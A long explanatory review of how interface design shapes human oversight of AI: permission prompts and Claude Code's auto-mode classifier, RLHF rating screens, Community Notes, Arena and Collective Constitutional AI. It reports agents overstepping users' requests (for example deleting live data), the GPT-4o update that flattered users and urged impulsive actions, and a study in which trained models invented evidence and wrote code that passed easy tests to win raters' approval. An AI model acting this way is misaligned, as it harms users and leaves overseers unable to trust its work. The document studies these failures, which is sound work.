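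People who saw the short prompt also understood less about the requests. Most of the improvement on the other screens came from adding facts. The last two screens contained the same facts and differed only in how well they were organised. Better organisation saved about five seconds per decision and may have reduced unsafe approvals, but the estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more.

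The organised version did not help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with it, the same number as with the log. A single sentence about the consequence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several others.

The more informative screens also took more time. At the median speeds, answering 100 prompts would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the screen organised around consequences. The volunteers answered only 12 prompts and could not turn them off, which many Claude Code users do. Half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, which gave them a reason to stay alert that people rarely have at work. The experiment shows that a short prompt can reduce understanding, but it does not show that a longer one would do better on a developer's hundredth request of the day.

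### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

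These are shares of flagged sessions only, so they depend on what the safety system flags. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions of each kind, and 12 in each group cause serious harm. If the system flags 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes are equally dangerous. Nothing in Anthropic's announcement suggests that flagging rates differed this much, but it doesn't give the totals needed to rule that out. The system could also have flagged manual sessions at a higher rate, in which case the shares would understate auto mode's advantage.

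Users also chose their own mode. Some may have approved actions manually because their projects were riskier, or people who tried auto mode early may have been better at setting limits. Anthropic could address both problems by randomly assigning willing users to a mode and comparing serious harm across all their sessions.

### Handing routine approvals to a classifier

In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without review, and a classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest permission rules, so the classifier reviews actions that would otherwise have run unchecked. As a result, more actions get some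 kind of review, but people do much less of the reviewing. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most Claude apps, which are used by many people without programming experience.

The classifier itself works from a simplified record, which includes the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the results of those actions. Anthropic found that including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted, perhaps because the agent's account of its work swayed the classifier. This resembles the laboratory results in which persuasive reasons made people follow an AI without improving their decisions, though a model and a tired developer may be swayed for quite different reasons.

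*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no sign that seeing fewer prompts makes people more careful with the ones that remain. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven. When a model handled eight routine actions and people saw only the other ten, they allowed 46%.

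A third group set their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose to allow, forbid or be asked about each category, and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who approved everything individually. They had explicitly approved most of the actions that got through. All three groups felt highly in control.

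Yan's results may not apply to developers who answer hundreds of prompts. The session took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to tire, and cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 may not have relieved them much. Some participants may also have liked the unrequested actions, since most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

Another way to reduce prompts is to confine an agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage it can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Users don't have to judge each command, but someone has to set the sandbox's limits correctly.

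In an August 2026 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison agreed that constantly asking people to confirm actions does not make them safe and that auto mode is an improvement. But he objected that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he asked for more independent confirmation of its safety claims. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which limits the damage from a missed action whether a person or a model reviewed it.

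How much the remaining 11% matters depends partly on how much more agents do in auto mode. The testers missed 910 dangerous commands and the classifier missed 116. If those rates held in real use, auto mode would let through more dangerous actions than human reviewers would only if agents attempted nearly eight times as many. That seems like a large increase, although auto mode encourages people to leave agents running for hours. The classifier's advantage over a careful reviewer with a good screen would be smaller and might disappear. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

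Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for long research tasks but switches back to approving each step when Claude Code reviews a colleague's code on the engineer's behalf.

Users also know what they meant, which the classifier has to infer. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A request to clean up some code, for instance, does not necessarily include permission to overwrite its history. A short question to the user could help in these cases, but auto mode brings the user back only after the classifier blocks something, so the user is not asked when the classifier wrongly infers consent.

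## Rating screens and the preference labels they produce

A rater's click becomes one of thousands of preference labels used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike a click on a permission prompt, it has no immediate effect, and the rater may never find out what a model learned from it.

### How a click trains a model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual process:

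1. A rater reads a request and two answers to it, and picks the better answer.
2. Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them. This is typically a language model that they have altered to output a single number, the score of an answer.
3. Developers train the main model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it answered before.

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

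probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A response that leads by 1 gets 73%, and one that leads by 2 gets 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Formally, they minimise the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice.

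Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the message in which the coding agent reports removing 214 unused files, and 30 prefer the one in which it reports leaving a folder alone. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores the first message about 0.85 higher than the second, which is the natural logarithm of 70/30. Only the difference between the scores affects the fit, so the model learns which answer raters prefer, not whether either is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may well be wrong, because it only has to look better than the alternative.

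Training can then exaggerate the preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the formula for an ideal case, in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(lead/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally gave the two messages equally often and λ is 0.5, it will report removing the files 84% of the time. If λ is 0.1, it will give the cautious message about once in 5,000 times. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how a preference that 70% of raters share can become something a model does almost every time.

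### What one click leaves out

A 70–30 split may come from 100 raters with firm views, or from 40 who are sure they prefer the same response and 60 who are guessing and split evenly. The reward model gets the same data in both cases. That data also doesn't show whether a rater chose a response after opening the folder or because its tone was more confident.

Some screens ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer to another. According to Lambert, early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each rating to a choice between A and B before training the reward model, so the model was not trained on how strong the preferences were.

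Other projects collect more than a choice, in several ways:

- **Uncertainty.** Annotators for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could answer "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". They also saw a reference answer and had to put correctness before style.
- **Reasons.** The screen in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) has raters highlight the passages they like and dislike before they choose. They can mark the same words both ways, for example if they like the content but not the wording.
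- **Second thoughts.** In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), people who had chosen between two screen designs later wrote two or three sentences explaining why, and could change their choice if their reasoning had changed.
- **Facts.** Annotators for *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tick boxes for information that an answer leaked or left out, and explain their preference in writing. An AI model then checks whether each factual claim in the explanation appears in the source, and flags explanations that mention only style.

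The annotators for *PrivacyAlign* also see an AI's comparison of the two answers, but only after submitting their own, so the AI can't influence their original label.

All of this takes time, and designers have little evidence on which additions are worth the time. Lambert calls interface design for this work "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied how small changes affect the answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers' technical reports often give partial reasons, or none, for their choice of instructions, answer format and method of combining labels. Two experiments compared different screens or instructions, but both used simulated robots or vehicles instead of text.

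### One pair at a time or whole groups

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a rating screen that shows much more than the usual pair of video clips. A circular chart shows all of a simulated robot's recent movements, with similar ones side by side. Lines mark the comparisons the rater has made and those the software suggests. The rater selects two groups of clips and decides which is better. The software turns this one answer into as many labels as there are clips in the larger group.

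Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning tried both screens half an hour after first seeing them. They spent 21 minutes with each, rating clips to teach a one-legged robot to move to the right. They produced 86.7% more labels with the fuller screen than with the pairs, and 10.8% of the labels from the fuller screen were wrong, compared with 12.8% from the pairs. The robots trained on these labels earned an average reward of 1043 with the fuller screen and 648 with the pairs. The fuller screen led to the better robot in seven of the ten sessions, but with so few people the difference could be chance, and Kompatscher and colleagues claim no statistical significance.

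So the simpler screen did not increase participation here, at least as measured by items covered. The 86.7% increase was in labels, not decisions, because one decision about two groups of eight clips counts as eight labels. Wrong labels multiply in the same way. Calculated from the averages, the fuller screen produced about 91% more correct labels and 58% more wrong ones. Kompatscher and colleagues warn that a careless rater could use the fuller screen to add a lot of noise very quickly.

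The robots could have improved because of the extra labels or because raters with an overview chose more useful comparisons. A simulation of six tasks partly separates these explanations. When simulated raters chose their own groups, the robots earned rewards 69% higher than with pairs, on a scale that makes the tasks comparable. With the same number of labels for every method, groups that the software chose did worse than pairs, while groups that the simulated raters chose still did better, though not significantly. This suggests that a good choice of comparisons may help even without extra labels. However, the simulated raters chose groups using the true rewards, which no person using the screen could see.

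The participants found the fuller screen more useful but harder to use. The one who got the study's best result, using the fuller screen, still described it as more mentally demanding. Another preferred the pairs because there were only three options. Each participant had agreed to a two-hour session for a €30 voucher, so the study can't show whether people would keep using the harder screen for weeks. It also didn't test what participants understood. The design may not carry over to text, because people can take in eight short clips of a falling robot at a glance, but not eight long answers.

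### Getting raters to answer as the algorithm assumes

Kompatscher and colleagues hid the reward model's predictions to avoid influencing the raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, took nearly the opposite approach. An algorithm that learns from preferences has to assume something about how people choose, and the researchers tried to make people choose that way.

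Participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple delivery game. In one path, the vehicle might collect a coin worth one point while driving away from a goal worth 50, and in another it might head straight for the goal. Under the "partial return" assumption, people prefer the path that earned more points while they watched, so they choose the one with the coin. Under the "regret" assumption, they prefer the path with the better decisions, so they choose the direct route.

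The researchers tried to push people towards one assumption or the other, and compared each group with a control group. They then fitted a reward function to each group's choices and checked how often it led to near-perfect play.

| What changed | Assumption | People (control) | Choices moved towards it? | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen showed each path's points or regret | Partial return | 39 (42) | Yes | Better |
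| | Regret | 43 (42) | Yes | Better |
| People learned to calculate the number | Partial return | 10 (10) | Yes | Worse |
| | Regret | 10 (10) | Yes | Better |
| Same training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 (10) | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | 10 (10) | No | Better |
| Question: which path has "better immediate outcomes"? | Partial return | 9 (9) | Yes, slightly | Better |
| Question: which path "reflects better decision-making"? | Regret | 9 (9) | Not significantly | Better |

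Even a well-considered question can have an effect that its designers didn't intend. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with" so that they would think about the outcomes they could expect from there on. People's choices did not shift significantly towards being based on those expected outcomes, but they did shift significantly towards being based on regret.

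These interventions mainly made raters more consistent with the designers' assumptions. Everyone, including the control groups, had already learned how the game awards points. The displayed numbers were accurate and saved people some arithmetic, so they did inform raters in a narrow sense. But when two groups saw different numbers for the same paths, their preferences shifted in different directions. By choosing which number to display, the designers decided what counted as a better path. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are open about aiming to change how people express their preferences, not what they want.

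People who learned to calculate partial return followed the assumption closely, but the reward function fitted to their answers did worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to a limit on what an algorithm can learn from answers based on partial return. In the case where regret training had no effect, they suspect fatigue, because participants had to learn a difficult calculation and then a new game.

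People do not always follow a number on the screen. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots with each clip's true reward displayed above it, to help with close calls. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower reward, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy. If the designers had trained them to follow the number, the labels would have been more consistent but would have lost this information, which the reward did not capture.

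Both experiments could measure success because the games had a true reward. A company that rates chatbot answers usually has no such standard. If the company showed raters an estimated quality score and their agreement rose, it could not tell whether they understood the answers better or just copied the score.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Companies that have no correct answer to check ratings against can still check whether raters agree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this for two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people score AI answers or the harmfulness of requests on a 100-point scale. They looked for cases where the same person had scored very similar items at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 20% of the comparisons showed a gap that large. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

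In PluriHarms the figure was 36%. But it comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of these one request was more harmful than the other, so a gap of 15 points could be reasonable. The three pairs with equivalent meanings are better evidence. For those, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

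Ghafouri and colleagues offer several explanations. Some people have no opinion but answer because the task requires it. The researchers classified 25 of 44 contradictions about identical items in PRISM, including the greeting, this way. Others form a view on the spot, based on what comes to mind. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers also note that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change its results, which is an argument for the "cannot judge" button.

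The contradictions in PluriHarms skewed its labels. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points higher than the other half. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. A developer using the filtered labels would train a noticeably stricter model.

It's unclear whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better labels. There are no correct answers to check the labels against, and removing people at random from a small panel would also change some close votes. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the measure itself. Someone who scores everything near 100 never contradicts themselves, so if such people outnumber those who score everything near 0, consistent annotators will look strict. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering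 improves reward models. They found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company could not use those traits to screen applicants.

A self-consistency check is easy to run, because a company only has to show raters some items twice. But a rater who always prefers the agent that deleted more files would pass. The check also misses people who consistently understand "helpful" differently from their colleagues. Items with known answers would catch some of these raters. Neither analysis varied the screen, so they can't show how many of the contradictions a better screen would prevent.

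### When working conditions change the labels

A rater's preferences may also change while they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters who work for long periods under stress or with distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They call a lasting change like this a "rater state shift". It would be a problem if many raters shifted in the same direction, because collecting more labels would not cancel out the effect.

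Suppose 20% of labels come from raters in such a state, and that state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If raters would otherwise split evenly, 53% of all labels would favour the comforting answer, and collecting more labels would not change that share. The reward model would score the comforting answer about 0.12 higher than the alternative. Under the ideal training formula with λ at 0.1, the trained model would then give the comforting answer 77% of the time instead of 50%.

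Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also make correlated errors, as reviewers who share a misleading summary do. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, so they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the three-point shift harder to measure precisely but does not enlarge it.

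These figures are all illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators, and there is no direct evidence that strain changes preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore propose that companies audit whether raters' choices drift within a session, and whether the drift follows the share of distressing requests they have recently seen. Companies would also have to rule out changes in topic, instructions and the model that produced the answers as causes. If the labels stayed stable after these checks, that would count against the hypothesis that strain affects them.

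Outsiders can do only part of this, such as testing whether finished models become more validating when users are distressed. Public datasets often include the time of each label, but they don't reliably identify the rater and rarely record workload or breaks. If a dataset keeps only the two answers and the choice, outsiders can't use it to tell how long the rater had been working.

### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

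Users of AI products also produce labels, usually with even less on the screen than paid raters have. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

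The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. The user test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that the company had just added to the training. If users tend to reward agreement, sycophancy would show up as an improvement in this test.

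A thumbs-up shows how an answer struck someone at the time. Someone who asks whether to quit their job tonight may be grateful for encouragement, but a month later, when they can no longer rate the answer, they may regret quitting. To understand how good the answer was, they would have needed to know how the advice turned out, and no redesign of the buttons could provide that information at the time.

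OpenAI's account establishes that the company trained on this feedback and withdrew the resulting update, but not that the thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI doesn't report results from a model trained without the new signal.

OpenAI's account also doesn't show that the simplicity of the buttons caused the problem. It doesn't compare them with a fuller form, or discuss what users knew about how OpenAI would use their clicks. That knowledge could matter, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system, and sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it better behaviour. A note beside the thumbs reading "this trains future models" might therefore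 change the labels, though perhaps not for the better, and might also discourage some people from clicking.

### Answers that convince hurried raters

A model trained on people's approval might learn to give answers that only look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 people hired online had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and 10 students had ten minutes to check it and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers compared answers from before and after RLHF training, using two different reward models for the story task.

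| Task and reward model | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, trained for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The answers were hardly more accurate after training. On the stories, the model learned to select or invent supporting evidence. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to try. The students' catch rate fell even though they could see the whole program.

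Later work casts serious doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026) and found major bugs in its code. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, with no story. It therefore had no means of judging whether an answer was correct, and the main model could not learn to answer correctly. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

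Chandna and colleagues then corrected the story task with the general reward model, restoring the full text for both models and switching to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. They found no sign that the language model was learning to exploit the reward model.

This was one of three set-ups, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people. The newer language model explains part of the difference. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Wen's participants did accept more wrong answers, but the models that gave those answers had a training fault that a developer would normally try to fix. Chandna and colleagues still consider the general risk plausible. They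 distinguish between feedback from annotators, as in this experiment, and feedback from users, which they say has led production systems to mislead people.

The original paper's lead author told Chandna and colleagues that the story was left out intentionally, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full text either. They reply that those judges had other help in working out the answer. In effect, the reward model was a rater with an oversimplified screen, able to judge how convincing an argument sounded but not to check it against the story. The corrected experiment shows how much training can improve when the evidence is available, but it restored the story to both models at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from a better-informed judge.

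## Public platforms that pair a simple vote with a complex rule

Some public platforms ask a question as easy as ChatGPT's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then use a much more complicated rule to combine the answers. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers rate corrections to misleading posts, and AI now writes many of these corrections. Visitors to the website Arena compare chatbots. In the 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public voted on principles for a chatbot. People can take part in all three without knowing how their answers become a result.

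### How Community Notes scores a note

In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone if its ratings meet a set rule. At first, 84% of the ratings had to be "helpful". Since March 2022, the rule has instead been based on agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach known as bridging.

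Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the programme's original name, set out the formula. It predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is the overall mean, or how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's intercept, or how lenient this person is.
- *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is the product of the viewpoint factors. It is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.
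- *i*ₙ is the note's intercept, the helpfulness that the other terms can't explain. This is the note's score.

The software estimates the viewpoint factors from past ratings, without asking raters about their politics. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that, in practice, negative factors correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters. A note passes if it scores at least 0.40, counts as not helpful if it scores −0.08 or below, and "needs more ratings" if it scores in between.

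The software fits the formula by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. In the 2022 version, the penalty on intercepts was five times the penalty on factors (0.15 against 0.03). The software therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and to the note itself only where viewpoint doesn't explain the support.

Suppose μ and leniency add up to 0.2 for every rater, and every rater has a viewpoint factor of +1 or −1. If those values stay fixed, the 2022 penalties give these scores:

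| Ratings | Helpful | Score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 helpful, all from one side | 100% | 0.13 | No |
| 8 helpful from one side, 2 not helpful from the other | 80% | 0.29 | No |
| The same, plus 1 helpful from the larger side | 82% | 0.29 | No |
| The same as the second row, plus 1 helpful from the smaller side | 82% | 0.46 | Yes |
| 4 of 5 helpful on one side, 3 of 5 on the other | 70% | 0.49 | Yes |

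The note with the lowest share of helpful ratings gets the highest score. *Needs More Ratings* points out that an extra supporter can even lower a score. In the second row, a "helpful" rating from someone with a factor of 1.5 on the larger side would lower the score slightly, from 0.295 to 0.291, because the model had predicted even stronger support from such a person. The real calculation adjusts all the values together. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the calculation covers about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and X repeats it every hour.

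### What raters know about the rule

Raters see the note, the three answers and an optional list of reasons. X says it will show a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful, and it publishes the code and data. Meta, which has a similar programme, explains the idea with an example of three people rating notes about football. It is unsurprising when the two who normally agree both like a note, but support from the third is more informative.

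These explanations resemble the short descriptions of ranking rules that worked well in the laboratory. However, a rater who reads them wouldn't expect the case in the third row of the table, where another vote in favour has no effect.

X also announced the 2022 change in a banner on the rating screen. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses this change to study how contributors' ratings shifted. But raters learned of the new rule just as it began to affect which notes passed, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't show how much the explanation mattered. Less polarised ratings also wouldn't prove that people understood the rule.

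The rule can work even when raters don't understand it. In a December 2021 survey, Wojcik and colleagues compared notes that the old and new methods chose using ratings volunteers had already given. People who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for the old method. The raters had the same buttons and the same knowledge in both cases, so only the calculation can explain the difference.

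The 41% is probably too high, because Twitter used this survey to choose among several candidate rules, and the best result in such a comparison tends to be partly luck. A second survey, which tested only the chosen rule, found a reduction of 26%. It had no comparison group for the old rule, and it included some notes that scored too low for Twitter to show.

### Who rates, and which notes they skip

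In the first 45 weeks of the Community Notes pilot, 2,558 people wrote notes and 7,544 did the easier job of rating them. This is the closest thing to a comparison between a simple task and a demanding one, but writing and rating are different jobs, not two versions of the same interface. X has also required newer contributors to rate notes before they can write any, which would produce more raters than writers even if both tasks were equally easy.

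Most raters give few ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calculates that the most active 1% give 23.1% of all ratings, and the top 10% give 61.5%. *Needs More Ratings* examined about 153,000 older notes that had no verdict but had cleared every other main test, and found that 44% received no further ratings from eligible raters after the first day.

A simple voting button doesn't make a claim easier to check. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, asked 382 people how hard it would be to check claims in 2,250 posts about vaccines. X had shown a note on 9.3% of the posts judged easiest and 5.0% of those judged hardest. Volunteers had written just as many notes for the hard posts, but fewer people had rated those notes. There was no sign that raters rejected them more often, and they seem to have skipped them instead.

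Wack and colleagues can't attribute the whole gap to raters avoiding effort, because each post had only two judges, who often disagreed about its difficulty, and notes on hard claims also cited fewer sources. But counting only the total number of ratings would miss the problem, because the easy posts keep the total high.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that X displayed 10% of the notes in a dataset that runs to July 2024, and that 30% of those later disappeared. In October 2026, The Straits Times reported in *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* that the monitoring company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the US midterm elections.

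The notes that do appear can be very accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 check of notes about COVID-19 vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. At that time, AI could not yet write notes.

### People rating notes that AI wrote

Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to propose notes, which carry a label on the rating form, but only people rate notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that the number of notes shown each day has grown by 86% since then. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that passed, while using 22% of the ratings. It used a smaller share of the ratings partly because a model predicts from early ratings which notes will fail and withdraws them.

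Whether AI notes are better depends on the measure. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes over seven months. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer and found that X showed 13% of its notes and 18% of the human notes on the same posts, yet individual raters preferred the AI's notes. The AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. The penalty on intercepts pulls scores towards zero when ratings are scarce.

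Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes appeal across the political spectrum, but they estimate that neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The AI label may also have affected these ratings.

X also trains its AI writer on what people have found helpful before, so the ratings now partly serve as preference labels and carry the same risk of rewarding notes that only look right. Detecting this would require checking a sample of AI notes against the evidence.

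### Arena's votes and what sways them

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, lets anyone question two AI models at once. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how visitors read the answers of "Model A" and "Model B" and click to say whether A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. By early 2024 the site had more than 300,000 votes, according to a screenshot in *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

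The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula from reward modelling, but scores each model instead of each answer. Beating a strong model therefore raises a model's score more than beating a weak one. The site displays scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

Voters don't need to know any of this for the ranking to measure their preferences. They do need to understand the answers if the ranking is to measure quality, and a visitor who asks about tax law may not know which answer is correct. Length and formatting are much easier to see. Arena's developers responded with "style control", which adds those features to the formula. *VisionArena* (2024), about a version of the site for questions about images, gives the method. In simplified form:

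log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Here γ is the influence of style, which the software estimates from the votes. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and the extra length is worth 0.4. The wordier model wins 60% of votes and would rank higher under the plain formula, but the two tie under style control. In *VisionArena*, some models dropped a long way after style control was applied, and rankings for image captions changed most.

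The correction assumes that style can be separated from substance. If the longer answers won because they included a warning that users needed, style control removes a real advantage. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes that Arena's 2024 analysis could not settle whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. The paper studies about 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. Bold text and varied vocabulary were most consistently linked to winning. These are correlations, which may arise because better models use more of both.

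Careless voting is harder to correct. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) tests how arbitrary votes change the rankings and observes that Arena's filters are better suited to catching bots than to telling thoughtful votes from thoughtless ones. If a fifth of voters click at random, a model that would otherwise win 70% of the time will win 66%. This shrinks the gaps between models but mostly preserves their order. Votes that deliberately favour one model do more damage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that Arena may make such voting easier by telling companies when testing begins and which aliases their models have.

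*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the early Arena site as free and open to anyone without registration. Visitors were unpaid, but free use of leading chatbots may have been the main attraction, so Arena's turnout doesn't show that four buttons attract more people than a longer form would. To test whether a longer form reduces voting, Arena could randomly ask some visitors for a reason with each vote and see how many stop voting.

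### Writing a chatbot's principles by public vote

Constitutional AI is a method of training a model on a written list of principles. Anthropic normally writes the list itself. For Collective Constitutional AI, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to write one from public input. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own.

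Polis also looks for agreement across viewpoints, and *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) names such systems as an inspiration for Community Notes. But Polis sorts people into opinion groups, while Community Notes places them along a continuous scale. Suppose 80 participants belong to one group and 20 to another. A statement supported by 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one has 74% support overall. A statement supported by 65% of each group has 65% overall. A majority rule ranks the first statement higher, but a rule that multiplies the two groups' support ranks the second higher, at 0.42 against 0.09.

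*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate stage after the vote that transformed the public's input before training. Someone has to turn a statement such as "AI should admit uncertainty" into an instruction for choosing between two answers, merge it with similar statements and decide which ones have enough support. A participant could therefore understand Polis perfectly and still not know how a vote would affect the model.

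*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the resulting model as at least as good as the standard one and the process as a route to more democratic AI, but objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The model's quality doesn't show that participants understood the process or would have endorsed the final wording. Turnout is also uninformative, because it depended largely on how large a sample of the public the organisers recruited.

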